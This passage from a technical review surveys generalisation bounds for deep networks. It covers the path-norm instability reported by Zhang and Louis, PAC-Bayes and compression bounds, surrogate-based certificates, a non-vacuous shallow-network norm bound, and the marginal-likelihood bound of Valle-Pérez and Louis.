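Changing the learning rate can also reverse how the path norm responds to random labels. When Zhang and Louis trained with momentum on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as they randomised more labels. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose as they randomised more labels. A researcher who tried only one of these rates could therefore conclude either that harder data increase the path norm or that they reduce it, depending on the rate.

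Zhang and Louis see a parallel in linear regression, where many weight vectors fit the data exactly and the training method determines which one we get. The same norm can keep growing with n for one of these solutions and level off for another. How a bound changes with more data therefore depends on the solution as well as the norm.

They measured this instability by comparing pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The runs varied in optimiser, learning rate, stopping rule and random seed. On CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms typically differed between two such runs by a factor of about 40 for Network-in-Network, a fairly shallow convolutional network. The factor was about 10²³ for ResNet-50 and about 10⁷⁰ for the 121-layer DenseNet. Depth makes the instability worse because the differences in each layer's norm multiply. If each norm in a 50-layer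 network changes by a factor of 3, the product changes by a factor of about 7 × 10²³.

One objection is that a measure should change with the optimiser, since different optimisers find different functions. Zhang and Louis agree, but argue that it should then change along with the test error. Stability alone is not enough, because the parameter count is stable in these comparisons but is the same for true and random labels.

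### When the weights can grow without changing the function

Networks with very different weight norms can compute the same function. Many modern networks rescale the outputs of each layer to a standard size, so multiplying that layer's weights by a positive constant does not change the function. Such a network is scale-invariant, meaning that f(cθ) = f(θ) for all weights θ and every c > 0.

Zhang and Louis use this property to construct two training runs that compute the same function at every step, although the weights grow exponentially in one of them. If the weights are c times larger, the gradient is c times smaller, because the same change in the weights is now a smaller relative change. A learning rate c² times larger compensates exactly. So if a run with momentum, weight decay and a constant learning rate η₀ has weights θ_t after t steps, a second run with learning rate

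η_t = η₀ · α^(−2t−1)

and suitably adjusted weight decay has weights α^(−t)·θ_t. Here α is a constant slightly below 1, within a range that depends on the momentum and weight decay.

For example, with η₀ = 0.1, momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005, the theorem allows α = 0.9995. After 20,000 steps, the weights in the second run are about 22,000 times larger than in the first. The product of the norms of five such layers is about 5 × 10²¹ times larger, but both runs give the same predictions.

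Zhang and Louis confirmed this on MNIST with a fully connected network that normalises each hidden layer. As they made the learning rate grow faster, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error barely changed.

Rescaling whole layers of a plain ReLU network without changing its function leaves the product of the layers' norms unchanged. In a scale-invariant network, each layer's weights can grow independently without changing the function, so the norm of the raw weights carries no information about it. Dividing each layer's weights by their norm before computing a measure would remove this source of error, but it would not remove differences between optimisers that find different functions.

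## Which guarantees come close to the measured error, and do they explain it?

Norm-based bounds on the error of deep networks are usually far above 100%. Several other guarantees are well below 100%, and on easy data a few come within two or three percentage points of the test error. Most of these other guarantees either apply to a noisy or compressed version of the trained network or rely on data held out from training, so researchers disagree about whether they explain why the original network generalises.

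### Letting gradient descent choose the noise

The PAC-Bayes proof of Neyshabur and colleagues adds the same amount of noise to every weight and uses a worst-case lemma to keep the noise small. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy instead gave each weight its own mean and noise level, measured the training loss of the noisy network directly, and used gradient descent to minimise the bound itself.

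The complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound is about √(KL/2n), where KL is the divergence between the distribution Q over trained weights and the distribution P fixed beforehand. Suppose P gives a weight the mean v and standard deviation σ, and Q gives it the mean u and standard deviation s. This weight then contributes

½ · [ (u − v)²/σ² + s²/σ² − 1 − log(s²/σ²) ]

to the divergence. If the network doesn't need the weight, Q can match P and the contribution is zero. If the weight has to be accurate to a tenth of σ and lies one σ from v, it contributes about 2.3. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term reaches 100% when the divergence is 100,000, or about 43,000 weights of this kind. A network may have many more weights than that, as long as most of them tolerate a lot of noise.

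Dziugaite and Roy's bounds were non-vacuous for networks trained on MNIST with true labels and vacuous for random labels. They limit the network's average error when random noise is added to its weights, not its error with the original weights.

### From bits to an error bound

Compression gives a similar bound with a simpler proof. For a single network fixed before anyone sees the data, the error exceeds the training error by more than √(log(1/η)/2n) with probability at most η. Now assign each possible network h a weight P(h), also in advance, so that the weights add up to at most 1, and set η = P(h)·δ for network h. The failure probabilities then add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every network satisfies

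error ≤ training error + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If we can store the network in a file of C bits, we can choose P so that log(1/P(h)) is at most C·log 2 + 2·log C. The second term accounts for specifying the file's length.

For a network that compresses to one kilobyte (8,000 bits), with 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 5,545 + 18 + 3 = 5,566. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a complexity term of 0.236. If the compressed network misclassifies 5% of the training examples, its error on new data is at most 28.6%. Compressing it to 250 bytes would halve the complexity term to about 12 percentage points. Without compression, a million weights of 32 bits each would give a term of about 1,490%.

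The formula contains neither depth nor width. An extra layer affects the bound only through the bits needed to describe it, so a layer that copies its input barely changes the bound. The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. A file that reproduces n random labels from ten classes needs about 3.3 bits per label, which makes the complexity term about 107% for any n.

In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues compressed trained networks to fewer parameters by using the layers' robustness to noise, but their bound was still vacuous. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues went further in 2022 by training networks in a subspace, where a few thousand numbers determine all the weights, and then rounding and encoding those numbers. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites their error bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which holds with at least 95% probability. Both guarantees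 apply to the compressed network, whose predictions can differ from the original's.

Lotfi and colleagues, among others, have since extended such bounds to language models. The usual loss for next-token prediction is the negative logarithm of the token's predicted probability. It has no upper limit, so the proof needs a modified loss that does. One way to do this is to mix a small share of uniform guessing into every prediction. With a share of 0.001 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss cannot exceed 17.7, but the range of the loss also multiplies the complexity term. The proofs must also allow for dependence between tokens in a text. According to Wilson, the bounds are non-vacuous for models with billions of parameters, and recent versions become tighter as models grow.

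### Certifying the original network through a simpler one

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, transfer a guarantee from a simple surrogate to the original network. The original can be wrong on an input only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

error of original ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement requires held-out inputs but not their labels. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 images for this and bounded the error of an ordinary ResNet-18. On MNIST, they used a smaller convolutional network. Figures are percentages, and the bounds hold with 99% probability.

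| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the original network | 0.50 | 5.84 |
| Bound, surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Bound, compressed surrogate | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Bound, PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Norm-based bound of Galanti and colleagues | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10²¹ |

The tightest results involve no measure of complexity, because the surrogate learns from a random subset of the training data and the remaining examples serve as an ordinary test set. The other two surrogates, one compressed and one PAC-Bayes, also depend heavily on held-out data. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues trained the compressed surrogate on half of the training set before compression began. The compressed part is only about 30 bytes and barely improved the predictions. They first trained the PAC-Bayes surrogate on 60% or 70% of the training set, and its divergence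 from that starting point is only 1.6.

The method also counts every disagreement against the original network, even when only the surrogate is wrong. The compressed surrogate has a test error of 14.95% on CIFAR-10, so the two networks must disagree on at least 9% of images. No bound based on this surrogate could therefore be much below 24%. If someone labelled the 9,000 images used to measure disagreement, a direct test would give a bound of about 6.5%. The certificates are useful when labels are scarce, but they do not explain why the ResNet generalises.

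Bazinet and colleagues also computed bounds for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. The bounds apply to the original models, but for two-class classification rather than text prediction.

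### A norm-based bound below 100%

For networks with one hidden layer, a norm-based bound can be non-vacuous without compression or held-out data. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the path norm with the distance from initialisation. If hidden unit j has incoming weights w_j, initial weights w_j⁰ and output weight v_j, their measure is

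κ = Σ_j |v_j| · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖.

For inputs of norm 1, the bound on the gap is of order κ/√n, plus a term for the random features that the initial weights provide. Doubling a unit's weights does not double their distance from the initial ones, so the proof cannot use positive homogeneity. Lei and Xie instead divide the change in each unit's output by the distance its weights have moved. They then group the units by distance, each group covering a factor of two, which adds only logarithmic factors.

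The experiments used ReLU networks trained to distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST, with 13,007 examples, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The bound stayed below 1 at every width, up to 262,144 hidden units on MNIST and 131,072 on CIFAR-10. None of the earlier bounds computed in the experiments stayed below 1 in all settings.

This guarantee holds for the original network, but in an easy case. Guessing between two classes gives an error of about 50%, so a bound below 1 can still be uninformative. Training stopped once the training error fell below 10% or after a fixed number of passes, so the weights had little time to move. The network also had only one hidden layer, so the result does not show whether the approach would work for deep networks.

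### How often does a random network fit the data?

Valle-Pérez and Louis derive a bound from p, the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, which Peleg and Hein found to fall with depth on tiny training sets. Statisticians call p the marginal likelihood. For two classes, and a network drawn at random from those that fit the data,

−log(1 − error) < ( log(1/p) + log n + log(1/δ) + log(1/δ′) ) / (n − 1).

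Here δ allows for an unlucky sample and δ′ for an unlucky draw of the network. If the labels are random, p is about 2⁻ⁿ and the bound is close to 50%, the error of guessing. With 10,000 examples, p = 10⁻³⁰⁰ and δ = δ′ = 1%, the bound is about 7%. So even a tiny probability of fitting the data can give a strong guarantee.

We can see why this works by adding the examples one at a time. Among the random networks that fit the first m examples, the proportion that also label the next one correctly is, on average, 1 minus the error after m examples. Multiplying these proportions gives p, so log(1/p)/n is roughly the average error over the learning curve from 0 to n examples. If the error falls like 1/√n, this average is twice the final error. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove more generally that when the error falls as a power of n slower than 1/n, the bound eventually falls at the same rate.

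The bound also avoids a penalty that can arise in PAC-Bayes bounds on weights. Reordering the units in a hidden layer of width 1,024 gives 1,024! sets of weights that compute the same function. If P treats all units alike and Q concentrates on one ordering, the divergence includes log(1,024!), or about 6,100, for each hidden layer. With 50,000 examples, this alone adds about 74 percentage points to the bound at depth 10 and 49 at depth 5. The bound based on p has no such penalty because p counts all the orderings together.

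Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets, each reduced to two classes. They estimated p by treating the outputs of random networks as a Gaussian process, which they are in the limit of infinite width. The bound rose as they randomised more labels, and across datasets it fell with more data at about the same rate as the test error. It also correctly ranked average pooling first, max pooling second and no pooling last. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST images, it closely tracked the change in error as they added layers.

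The bounds are fairly close to the measured errors. In later tests on MNIST, Zhang and Louis found a bound of 14.2% for a fully connected network whose test error was about 3%, and 10.1% for a ResNet-50 whose error was about 2%. When they shuffled the pixels to destroy the signal, the errors rose to 44–50% and the bounds to 50–53%.

Because the estimate assumes infinite width, it cannot show the effect of making a network wider. It also does not account for the optimiser. Applying the theorem to a trained network requires assuming that gradient descent finds functions with similar probabilities. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments that support this assumption but do not prove it. Their approximations of p also have no guaranteed accuracy.

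### Seven requirements

The table gives the verdicts Valle-Pérez and Louis reached in 2020 on their seven requirements. "Weight noise" stands for bounds based on how well a network tolerates changes to its weights, including the PAC-Bayes and compression bounds of 2017 and 2018.

| Requirement | Norms and margins | Weight noise | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger for harder data | yes | yes | yes |
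| Right trend with more data | mixed | yes | yes |
| Right differences between architectures | mixed | mixed | yes, except width |
| Right differences between training methods | mixed | yes | no |
| Non-vacuous and close to the error | no | mixed | yes |
| Efficient to compute | yes | mixed | mixed |
| Rigorous | yes | mixed | mixed |

Norm bounds do best on the last two requirements because norms are easy to compute and the theorems need few assumptions. The marginal-likelihood bound is better at prediction, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, which limits it to about 100,000 examples.

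Some of these assessments now look too favourable. Zhang and Louis computed a standard PAC-Bayes measure for ResNet-50 and got nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed clearly, so the measure did not reflect how hard the data were. It was less sensitive to the optimiser than the path norm, which can change by orders of magnitude.

### Does a tight bound explain generalisation?

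Wilson argues that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. In his view, a model can be as flexible as we like if it has a soft preference for simple functions. His example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that increases with its order. This model fits a line to data that lie on a line, but it can also fit pure noise. On three regression problems, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as unpenalised ones of order 2 and 15 at every training set size.

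The weights P(h) in the compression bound encode the same kind of preference. Unlike a VC-dimension bound, the compression bound depends on the function that training finds. Wilson adds that after training, larger networks can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones, which would explain why extra parameters do no harm.

This answers the objection that a network able to fit random labels cannot have a useful guarantee. But the polynomial has an explicit penalty, while a neural network trained without regularisation does not. A complete explanation would have to show why training such a network produces a compressible function. Wilson suggests, as a partial answer, that simple solutions may occupy far more of the weight space than complicated ones, and calls larger models' stronger preference for simple solutions an open question.

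Zhang and Louis examined both parts of what they call the tightest available bound, the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues. The training error of the compressed network was large and rose towards the test error as n increased. The divergence, which should measure complexity, stayed almost flat as n increased, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound mainly reflects the quality of the compression rather than how the original network generalises.

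The complexity term still falls like 1/√n when the divergence is flat, so a flat divergence is not a fault in itself. We would also expect training error to rise towards test error as the training set grows for a model with a few thousand parameters. The bound therefore gives a good account of the compressed network, which generalises because it is small. It does not explain why the original network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still make fewer errors on new data than the compressed one. Compression shows that a simple function with a moderate error exists, and Wilson's case would be stronger if the compressed and original networks made nearly the same predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bazinet and colleagues, about 15 points of the 35% bound came from disagreement between the two.

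Zhang and Louis prefer the marginal-likelihood bound, but they use it as a reference point without claiming that it is a full explanation. It is automatically stable under changes of optimiser because the optimiser does not enter the calculation. It also treats the network as a Gaussian process with fixed features, so it cannot explain cases where finite networks do better by learning features. Its success on images is evidence that the architecture is biased towards suitable functions before training. But log(1/p)/n is roughly an average of past errors, so a small value is mostly another way of saying that the network learns from few examples. It does not identify the property of the architecture that makes this possible.
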